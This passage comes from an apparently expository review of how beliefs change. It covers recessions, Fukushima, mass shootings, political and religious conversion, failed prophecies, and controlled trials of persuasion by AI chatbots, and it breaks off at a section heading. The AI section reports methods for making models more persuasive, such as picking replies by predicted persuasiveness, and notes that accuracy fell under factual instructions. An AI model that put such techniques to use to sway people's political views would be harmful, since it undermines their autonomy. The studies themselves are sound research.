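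An earlier version of this research, published in 2014, reported that recessions moved young people to the left. The journal retracted it because the results could not be reproduced. The new analysis, which covers more years and countries, finds a move to the right. In both versions, early adulthood is the sensitive period, but the reversal is a reason for caution about the rest of the findings.

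Other evidence in the review supports the newer result. Members of the US Congress who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were about 0.15 standard deviations more conservative on redistribution than their colleagues. A financial crisis between 1989 and 1996 hit some kibbutzim, Israel's collective communities, harder than others. In the worst-affected ones, members of all ages moved to the right at first, but the shift lasted only among younger members.

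One explanation is that people learn mostly from what they have lived through. If every year counts equally, one terrible year is 5% of a 20-year-old's experience and less than 2% of a 60-year-old's. Young people also have fewer settled views, so a recession at 20 may help form a political outlook, which is easier than replacing an existing one.

A lasting effect of 0.15 standard deviations is impressive compared with that of a typical persuasive message, which loses at least half its effect within ten days. But a recession goes on for months or years, and people experience it repeatedly, through a parent's lost job, a closed shop or a run of unanswered applications. That makes it more like a series of small signs than the sudden shocks that the claim about surprise describes. Whether a young person blames the government, the banks or immigrants for the recession also depends heavily on what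 other people tell them.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. News of the accident reached the whole world at once, so researchers can compare how countries responded. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* uses a survey taken shortly after the accident, covering more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, and finds that support for nuclear energy fell more in countries closer to Japan.

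Opinion changed greatly in Japan itself, where surveys in 2011 and 2012 often showed close to 80% of people opposing nuclear power, according to Earl's *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power in Japan after the Fukushima Disaster*. Yet national policy still favoured it. Earl attributes this to the "nuclear village", an alliance of government, business, local authorities, major media outlets and some scholars that kept promoting nuclear power despite the polls.

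Neither opinion nor policy changed much in Britain. About a third of people viewed nuclear power favourably, and UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy* reports no significant change after the accident. The British government reviewed its safety arrangements and continued planning new reactors.

Germany is about as far from Japan as Britain is, but it reacted quite differently. Opinion turned against nuclear power, especially among people who supported the governing parties, and the Greens gained support. The government quickly shut 7 of the country's 17 reactors and promised to close the rest by 2022. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) reports that the disaster made Germans more concerned about the environment but did not measurably affect their well-being. Terrorist attacks in Europe lowered people's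 satisfaction with life but did not change their political attitudes, so how upset people are is evidently a poor guide to how much their opinions will change.

Swiss opinion turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident and later recovered. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016) write in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* that the accident greatly affected Swiss attitudes. In 2011 the Swiss clearly agreed that the risks of nuclear power were unacceptable. By 2013, according to Expatica, a news site for people living abroad, the survey firm gfs-zürich had concluded that the effect had not lasted. The political decision to phase out nuclear power outlasted the change in opinion by years. In a referendum in May 2017, Swiss voters approved the energy law that included the phase-out.

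Averages like these can hide lasting changes in individuals' views. In *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed the same people about 15 months before the accident and about 20 months after it. Some had gone from supporting nuclear power to opposing it or being undecided. The researchers attribute the change in public acceptance to the accident and the discussions that followed, but two interviews three years apart can't separate the effect of the accident from that of the discussions.

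The difference between Britain and Germany suggests that the discussions mattered a lot. People in both countries saw the same explosions on television, and neither country expects tsunamis. But Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a major party that had argued for thirty years that nobody could make reactors safe.

### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of why policy can change when opinion hardly does, and why it can stay the same after opinion has moved a long way. His 1984 book on the theory, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, was based largely on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Thomas Birkland developed the part about disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a risk of greater harm, and that the public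 and officials learn of at about the same time.

A disaster first changes what a government pays attention to. A government can deal with only a few of the thousands of problems it could work on at once. The disaster forces one of them to the top of the list, and officials who could ignore it a week earlier now have to say what they will do.

They then need a proposal quickly. Drafting a law, estimating its cost and finding allies take years, so people who have already done this work have an advantage. Kingdon calls them *policy entrepreneurs*. They may be lobbyists, civil servants, academics or legislators, and they often have a solution long before they find a problem that will win support for it. When the disaster comes, they present their existing proposal as the answer.

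The proposal still has to get past its opponents. A disaster helps by making it embarrassing to block action, but only while people are paying attention. Kingdon calls this period an open *policy window*, which closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough.

The US law on oil spills followed this course. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, without agreeing on a bill. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and by August 1990 the Oil Pollution Act was law. Americans already opposed oil spills before the accident, but it made the issue more urgent, and so made it more damaging for Congress to keep disagreeing.

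Germany's response to Fukushima fits the theory equally well. In 2001 the country adopted a plan to phase out nuclear power, and the government abandoned it only in October 2010, five months before the accident. In March 2011, ministers could therefore bring back a policy that their opponents had written and defended, rather than invent one. In Japan, by contrast, the best-organised people in the debate wanted to keep the reactors.

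Birkland found a similar difference between earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. A well-organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. Hurricanes also caused enormous damage, but there was no comparable group for them, and the debate after each one tended to be about relief for the victims.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

After a mass shooting, both sides of the gun debate have proposals ready. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six members of staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted stricter laws on the sale of firearms rose from 43% in October 2011 to 58% days after the shooting, then fell to 49% by October 2013. The initial rise of 15 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, and 40% of it remained after ten months.

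That is a larger shift in opinion than most persuasive messages achieve, but it had little effect in Congress. In April 2013 a proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. In polls at the time, around 90% of the public supported such checks. The obstacle was a minority of senators and the well-organised voters behind them.

State legislatures reacted more. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin reported in 2020 that a mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills in the state where it happened over the following year. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws *loosening* gun restrictions after a shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures.

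This makes sense because people interpret the same event differently. Someone who thinks guns cause massacres sees a shooting as a reason to have fewer guns, while someone who thinks armed citizens stop massacres sees it as a reason to let teachers and churchgoers carry them. Both sides can keep their beliefs and use the public's attention to advance bills they already wanted.

In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Within five weeks, Congress passed a modest gun law that, among other measures, tightened background checks on buyers under 21. Gallup found that support for stricter gun laws rose from 52% in October 2021 to 66% in June 2022. By October 2022 support had fallen to 57%, but the law remained in force.

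Judging by these cases, someone who faked or engineered an event to change policy would not need to convert anybody, since a few weeks of attention can be enough to pass a law that outlasts the public's interest. But they would need organised people with a proposal ready and the votes within reach, and the event would give their opponents the same opportunity.

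## Political and religious conversion: life histories and long-term surveys

Someone who starts to want stricter gun laws after a massacre has changed one opinion and usually kept the rest. Conversion to a whole new outlook is much rarer. The best evidence of how rare it is comes from panel surveys, which question the same people for years.

### How often adults change their minds for good

The political scientists Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler argued in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002) that loyalty to an American political party resembles belonging to a religion or supporting a sports team. Green says in PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump’s rise* that this loyalty changes very gradually over adulthood, whatever happens in politics. The three also re-examined an earlier claim that the balance between the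 parties follows the economy and the president's popularity, and found effects only half as large, according to Wikisum's *Green, Palmquist, and Schickler Macropartisanship*.

Donald Trump's takeover of the Republican Party gave voters a good reason to reconsider their loyalties. In *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, Green and Platzman (2022) examined whether they did, using three panels that together ran from 2011 to 2020. In the largest, 4,013 people answered in all six rounds between December 2011 and January 2019. On a scale from −3 for strong Democrats to +3 for strong Republicans, their average moved from −0.19 to −0.15, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Green and Platzman also modelled individual changes, allowing for careless answers, and found that party loyalty was at least as stable as in panels going back to the 1950s. They conclude that large changes are rare within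 a single presidential term but common over a lifetime.

Other opinions look less stable, because people often give a different answer the second time. Some have changed their minds, while others were in a passing mood or misread the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separate the two by using a third interview. If a person's view really changed between the first and second interviews, the third answer should resemble the second. If one of those answers was a blip, the third is as likely to match the first. Their formula is

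expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are. When φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally good guides and there is no sign of lasting change. The closer φ is to 1, the more the changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were blips, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The true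 number could be about twice that, because if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 gave their new answer again, the total would also be 147. By their count, most items showed lasting change in under 1% of people, and no item showed it in more than 5%.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reached a similar result with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They compared two models on 536 sets of answers. The model that gives each person a fixed baseline fitted better in 71% of cases, the model that allows lasting changes fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

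Lasting change seems to come mainly from major public events, which gives some support to the surprise claim. In the first study, the items with the most lasting change were confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, confidence in banks, and expectations of finding a good job. The survey years included a financial crisis and a change of president. But in these cases the thing people were judging had changed. A Republican who trusted the White House under George W. Bush and distrusted it under Barack Obama had not undergone a political conversion. The data favoured lasting change in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars.

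Studies over longer periods leave more room for change. If 1% of people changed their view on a question for good every two years, and everyone was equally likely to do so, about 18% would have changed it at least once after 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and allows for continued change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagree partly because they have asked whether people change instead of how much.

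### Leaving communism

Panels of this size contain too few converts to show why they converted, so researchers turn to life histories. Former communists wrote some of the most detailed ones. In *The God That Failed* (1949), six writers who had been party members or close sympathisers describe how they lost their faith in communism.

Arthur Koestler joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931 and later travelled through Soviet Ukraine during the famine. He saw starving people at railway stations and told himself they were left over from the old order. He resigned from the party in 1938, after the Moscow show trials, the arrest of friends in the Soviet Union, and several months in one of Franco's prisons expecting execution. He remained attached to the Soviet Union until August 1939, when Stalin signed a pact with Hitler.

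The American journalist Louis Fischer called this final moment a "Kronstadt", after the naval base where Soviet troops crushed a sailors' rebellion in 1921. Some communists broke with the party over Kronstadt itself, while others kept their faith for years until another event became their "Kronstadt". Fischer's was also the pact of 1939, and his doubts had begun long before.

Gershman's account of auxiliary hypotheses explains better than the size of the shock why the Nazi-Soviet pact ended sympathisers' loyalty. The famine had killed millions of people, but many sympathisers excused it and the trials on the grounds that the Soviet Union was the main defence against fascism. The pact destroyed that excuse, so the famine and the trials now counted against Stalin.

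Whittaker Chambers, an American who worked for Soviet military intelligence, left it in 1938. In his memoir *Witness* (1952), he traces the break to an ordinary morning when he was watching his small daughter eat and noticed her ear. He thought it was too intricate to have come about by chance, which was incompatible with his atheism. He also describes reading a book by Vladimir Tchernavin, who had escaped from a Soviet labour camp, and fearing for his own life as Stalin's purges reached the intelligence service. Any of these might have been the cause, and because the memoir appeared fourteen years after he left, hindsight may have shaped which one he emphasised.

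In 1956 two shocks reached every communist party. On 25 February the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave a speech about Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress, and Western newspapers printed the text in June. On 4 November Soviet tanks entered Budapest to crush the Hungarian uprising.

The invasion was an event, but the speech reached most party members in the West as a text. Much of its content was already familiar, because exiles and hostile newspapers had been publishing similar accusations for twenty years. Party members had dismissed those accusations as enemy propaganda, but they could not easily dismiss the head of the Soviet party in the same way. Suppose a member is 90% sure that Stalin was a just ruler. Under Gershman's formula, an accusation from a newspaper that the member gives a 5% chance of being reliable lowers this to 89.5%. The same accusation from a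 source that the member gives a 95% chance of being reliable lowers it to 31%.

The speech therefore poses a problem for both sides of the argument about persuasion. Words alone shook people who had ignored the same facts for decades, which counts against a low limit on how much text can persuade. But the words had this effect because of who spoke them, and even an eloquent outsider could not have matched it.

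Membership figures show that many people left, though they can't separate the effects of the two shocks. The British party fell from about 33,000 members in February 1956 to about 25,000 two years later. The American party shrank from roughly 20,000 to about 3,000 over a similar period, although government prosecutions had been driving members out for years. The Italian party, with about 2 million members, lost only a tenth of them between 1956 and 1957. It ran clubs, festivals, cooperatives and town councils, so Italians who left risked losing much more than their party membership. All these parties also lost some members in quiet years, so the shocks did not cause every departure.

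The historians E. P. Thompson and John Saville show how the two shocks could combine. After the speech they stayed in the British party and started a dissident journal, *The Reasoner*, to argue for reform. They left in November over Hungary, and within a year they had a new journal and a circle of other former members, who helped to form the British New Left. Many departures from communism followed this order. Doubts accumulated for months or years, an event or a text made them impossible to ignore, and new friends made life outside the party bearable. The build-up of doubts resembles the affective tipping point, at which voters give up a favourite candidate after absorbing a certain amount of bad news.

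### Religious converts and their friends

Sociologists have studied people joining religious groups more closely than people leaving parties. In the early 1960s John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small group on the American West Coast that expected the world to be transformed. Its members were early followers of Sun Myung Moon, the founder of the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark concluded in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a full convert.

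The first three concerned the person's background. Converts felt a strong and lasting strain in their lives, were used to thinking about problems in religious terms, and had begun to see themselves as religious seekers. They then met the group at a turning point, when their old way of life no longer worked, perhaps because they had moved or lost a job. They formed a close bond with at least one member, and had few outside friendships or let them weaken. Finally, they spent a lot of time with other members, which turned people who only said they believed into committed workers for the cause.

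Of these conditions, the turning point is the closest to a surprising event. But a turning point such as losing a job is no more likely if Moon is the messiah than if he isn't, so in Bayesian terms it is not evidence for his teaching. The turning point gave people a reason to look for a new life and time to spend with new friends.

Later researchers agreed that friendships with members mattered but questioned most of the model's other conditions. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), tested the seven conditions on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. They found that bonds with members and intensive contact mattered, but that people could convert without most of the others. They also doubted converts' reports of strain before joining, since converts learn from the group to see their old lives as troubled. Greil and Rudy, in *What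 Have We Learned from Process Models*, compared ten case studies and reached a similar view of which conditions were indispensable. According to Breschel, Lofland said he had meant the model only as an example of how to study one movement.

People often seem to befriend members of a group before they adopt its beliefs. *Organizing Questions*, a set of teaching notes on new religions, states that emotional bonds with members usually precede intellectual ones. If so, a convert's friends not only pass on arguments but also change which sources the convert trusts, which makes the arguments more likely to persuade.

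Ordinary friendships may not change people's beliefs in this way. *Neither influence nor selection* tracked university students' political orientation and social networks, and found no sign that friends changed each other's politics or chose each other because of them. Students who share a dormitory can go months without mentioning politics, while a new member of Moon's group heard about little except its message.

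Most of these studies relied on people's recollections. In *Becoming Believers*, Smith and Stewart followed conversion as it happened. One researcher joined five new members of a spiritualist group and attended all its activities for 18 months. Smith and Stewart describe a many-sided change in how the members thought, shaped by the group's structure and setting. Because the study covered only five people in one group, it can't show how typical this change is.

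Some people report changing in an instant. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca found 55 of them after a newspaper in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ran a story about their research, and described the interviews in *Quantum Change* (2001). Most remembered the experience vividly, and many said that spirituality and peace of mind had replaced wealth and achievement as the things they valued most. Some had been desperate beforehand. Others changed during an ordinary activity such as watching television, with no outside event to set it off. What surprised these people was often a thought or a feeling. They were also volunteers who believed that their lives had changed for good, so the study can't show how many similar experiences wear off within a month.

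Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) contrast a classic view of conversion as sudden with a newer view of it as a gradual, rational search. They note that models meant to predict who will convert have had limited success. Both kinds of conversion probably exist, and one that looks sudden may be the last stage of a gradual one.

### Leaving extremist movements

People who leave violent movements often do so before they stop believing in the cause. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. These people more often said they left because they were exhausted or had become disillusioned with the group's leaders or strategy than because they had lost faith in its ideology. A shock that makes someone leave may therefore not change the belief that led them to join.

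The habits attached to a belief can also outlast it. Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States. Many described hateful thoughts and physical reactions that returned against their will years after they had rejected the movement, and some compared the experience to an addiction.

Friendship and argument both contributed to Derek Black's break with white nationalism. Black grew up as the heir to a leading white nationalist family, and at college in Florida a Jewish student invited Black to weekly Sabbath dinners. The host avoided the subject of race, but another friend from the dinners spent many months going through the evidence on race, crime and intelligence with Black, who renounced white nationalism in 2013. The friendships made Black willing to listen, but it was statistics and studies that changed Black's mind about race.

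Megan Phelps-Roper ran the Twitter account of the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals. In her memoir *Unfollow* (2019), she describes arguing online with David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger. He asked how the church could demand the death penalty for gay people when Jesus had told only those without sin to cast the first stone. Her mother had had a child outside marriage and been able to repent. Phelps-Roper had no answer, and stopped carrying the sign that called for the death penalty. She left the church in 2012, after elders had also treated her mother harshly. Abitbol's question was a short written argument that used only facts she already knew, and it started her doubts about a faith she had held since childhood. Individual cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, but researchers can now test something similar on many people at once by having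 AI talk with conspiracy believers.

### When prophecy fails

If surprise changes minds, it should do so most reliably when a person has staked everything on a prediction for a specific date and it fails. For almost seventy years, psychologists cited a case in which such a failure seemed to strengthen the believers' conviction.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings in space had sent her messages predicting that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) opens with a warning that argument is useless against conviction, which is quoted in *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016). The psychologists expected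 that members who had given up a great deal for the prophecy, and who had one another's support, would keep their faith after it failed and try to win new recruits.

Festinger and his colleagues reported that no saucer came, and that in the early hours of 21 December Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. They also reported that members who had been avoiding journalists then telephoned them with the news. Festinger made the episode a leading example of cognitive dissonance. On his account, people may relieve dissonance by persuading others that the belief is true.

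In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the period to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two main followers, sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. The book says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine, with a sequel in October. The researchers' notes describe Laughead and others trying hard to persuade a group of visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting.

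The notes also show how much the researchers influenced the group. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out, and she broke down in tears. Outside, he asked Laughead for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back in and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. This scene followed directly from reassurance by someone the group revered, though readers took it for spontaneous resistance to the facts. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts the researchers and their observers at about a third of the membership.

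The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of another UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on to teach under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her later teachings. According to Kelly, she does not defend the prophecy or the Christmas message in any of the volumes.

Kelly shows that the book is unreliable evidence, but some of his conclusions go further than his documents support. He treats Martin's 1955 statement as a recantation. She could equally have been revising what she had once believed to avoid admitting a mistake, as dissonance theory would predict. He found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly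 answers that Festinger and his colleagues had set out to test belief in the prophecy, and that Martin's circle shared a general belief in aliens before they met her.

Belief in the prophecy lasted only a few days after an event plainly contradicted it, so the case no longer shows that committed believers dismiss decisive evidence. But the failed prediction did not convert them, and they gave up little beyond the prophecy itself. Martin still believed that beings in space were speaking to her, and in May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer because a different medium had told them it would come.

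Other failed prophecies have had mixed results. In the early 1960s the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Kelly cites it as a case in which neither conviction nor recruitment followed the failure, but Hardyck and Braden reported that most of the group kept their faith but didn't try to spread it. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, two studies found that failed prophecies reduced recruitment.

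Kelly finds in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that, in the published cases, the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is that the group dies. Several scholars of religion have concluded that groups usually survive, but Kelly argues that they have mostly studied survivors, because groups that collapse quickly are gone before researchers can visit them. Groups that take their prophecies from a widely accepted source such as the Bible do better than those that rely on one person's revelations. This also fits Gershman's account, because Martin's followers had little to blame except Martin, whereas Bible readers can decide that someone got the calculation wrong and keep believing in the Bible.

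Dissonance theory doesn't depend on this one case. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author reply that thousands of experiments have tested it since. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God became more convinced of his divinity. But this result comes from a subgroup that selected itself by accepting the article, and the first evidence for the backfire effect also came from a subgroup. In a 2024 replication by many laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position. The main analysis did not find the larger shift that the theory predicted among people given a free choice about writing. The theory's defenders argue that the "low choice" group still felt fairly free.

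### Turning points and the people who stayed

Nearly everything known about how converts experience conversion comes from their own later accounts. To tell it as a story, they have to pick a turning point, and they pick it already knowing how things ended. Trump's supporters misjudged the effect of his criminal conviction even within weeks, and Koestler was writing about ten years after he resigned.

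The new group also teaches its members how to describe their conversion. In the 1970s, the sociologist James Beckford noticed that Jehovah's Witnesses described theirs as slow progress through study, with few dramatic moments. Their organisation presents faith as something people learn, and distrusts sudden inspiration. Evangelical Christians, whose churches expect a moment of rebirth, are more likely to describe one. The share of converts who report a sudden shock may therefore reflect the customs of their new community as much as what happened to them.

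Interviewing only people who left a movement adds another distortion, because it doesn't show how often the same events happened to people who stayed. Suppose 60 of 100 former members describe a shock in the year before they left. If only 20 of 100 loyal members had a similar shock in the same year, shocks look important, but if 60 did, shocks don't explain why people left.

The events of 1956 are useful because we know roughly how many people experienced them and did not leave the party. Every British communist heard about Khrushchev's speech and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, and about three-quarters were still members two years after the speech. The historian Eric Hobsbawm signed a public letter of protest over Hungary but stayed in the party for more than thirty years. A collection of essays by members who stayed would make the same events seem to have had almost no effect.

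Studies of leavers therefore exaggerate how much a shock can change beliefs, while studies of surviving sects make believers seem less likely to change their minds than they are. Panel surveys avoid both errors because they recruit people before anyone knows who will change. But if 1% of a panel of 2,000 people convert, that is only 20 converts, each of whom may have had a different reason.

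## Controlled trials of persuasion by conversational AI

David Abitbol could unsettle Megan Phelps-Roper's faith because he knew her church's scriptures well enough to find a weak point. Few people could do the same with a stranger who thinks NASA faked the moon landings, since believers have different reasons and the relevant details span engineering, photography and Cold War history. A large language model can answer each person's reasons within seconds, so researchers can run randomized trials with thousands of people to test whether written facts can change an entrenched belief.

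### Conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. They asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory in a short written conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

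Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

These results contradicted the common view that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. But people might have changed their minds because they saw the AI as neutral, or because its long, fluent replies wore them down. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by removing one possible cause at a time. In their first experiment with 1,290 believers, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The drop was about as large when they told participants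 in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the model to inform people without trying to persuade.

When the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the effect of the full conversation. Without them, the model relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, for example by asking people with theories about 11 September to think about the victims and first responders. The smaller effect is hard to reconcile with the surprise claim. However, a model that has to avoid facts may also become vaguer and clumsier. The experiment also could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the AI's manner or its neutral image may still have some effect.

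In a second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, the conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a group that discussed an unrelated topic. Among people who said that nearly everyone close to them agreed with the theory, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. Friends may help to sustain such beliefs, but argument can still weaken them, though the effect may not last once believers talk to those friends again.

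Overall, the two groups differed by 0.88 standard deviations, far more than the 0.1 that Coppock found for a typical political message. Part of that gap arises because only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher could take part. Their first answers therefore varied little, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large *d*.

Costello and others reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy theories.

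### The *Levers* experiments

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion on political questions, where the evidence is usually less one-sided than it is on the moon landings. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in conversations with AI models. The conversations covered 707 policy positions, involved 19 models and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

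Some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by about 9.0 points, or 48% more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5 points, or 52% more.

Hackenburg and colleagues then studied what makes one AI more persuasive than another. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The later training that shapes how a model behaves made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size were 3.5 points apart.

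The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download. It also made one model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI therefore won't necessarily be limited to the companies that control the largest models.

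The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Telling it to present facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and other psychological techniques were less persuasive than facts. Telling the model to use deep canvassing or moral reframing, which means appealing to the listener's own values, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Human canvassers had succeeded with deep canvassing, so perhaps it matters that the canvasser who listens is a person.

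Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But asking for more facts also made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the factual instruction and 78% under the others. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The errors may be only a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

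### Tailoring and conversation

Personal information about participants added little to AI's persuasiveness in two studies, though many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting it. In the *Levers* experiments, giving the model details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from personalization. In that study, GPT-4 tried to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on what schools should teach. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one tailored to their background and views. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons to change.

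Nearly all of these approaches worked, moving attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The motivational interview was the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration. The ordinary argument did no better than the generic message, whereas *Levers* found that conversation had an advantage. Both results may be right, because if conversation adds about 50% to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the gain is about 1 to 2 points, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5.

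Even without deliberate tailoring, an AI that answers what someone has just written is adapting to that person, whether or not it knows their age or party. The conspiracy experiments depended on this kind of adaptation. Using a psychological profile as well seems to add little. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued with Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version tailored its information to the person's claim and another tailored its appeal to their values, and the two reduced belief by similar amounts.

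### Candidates and campaign videos

Human campaigners have almost no effect on votes late in a general election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether AI does better, in experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

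A typical presidential advertisement in 2016 moved candidate ratings by 1.2 points. Even the American effects were larger than that, although the scales are not identical. The contrast between countries fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation for why campaigns fail, since Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years and had little left to learn about him. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, models were much less persuasive when they had to argue without facts.

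*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with a campaign video more directly. It tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. A video of 30 to 60 seconds increased the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for unauthorised immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI increased it by 20.3. These effects are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations on a yes-or-no measure. An earlier study by the same three researchers and others had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may be more persuasive. But a seven-turn conversation takes much longer than a short video, and the extra attention could explain some of AI's advantage over the video.

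The models also differed. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.7 percentage points on average and Grok 4 gained 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. These estimates are uncertain, but Claude ranked first and Grok last on both issues.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

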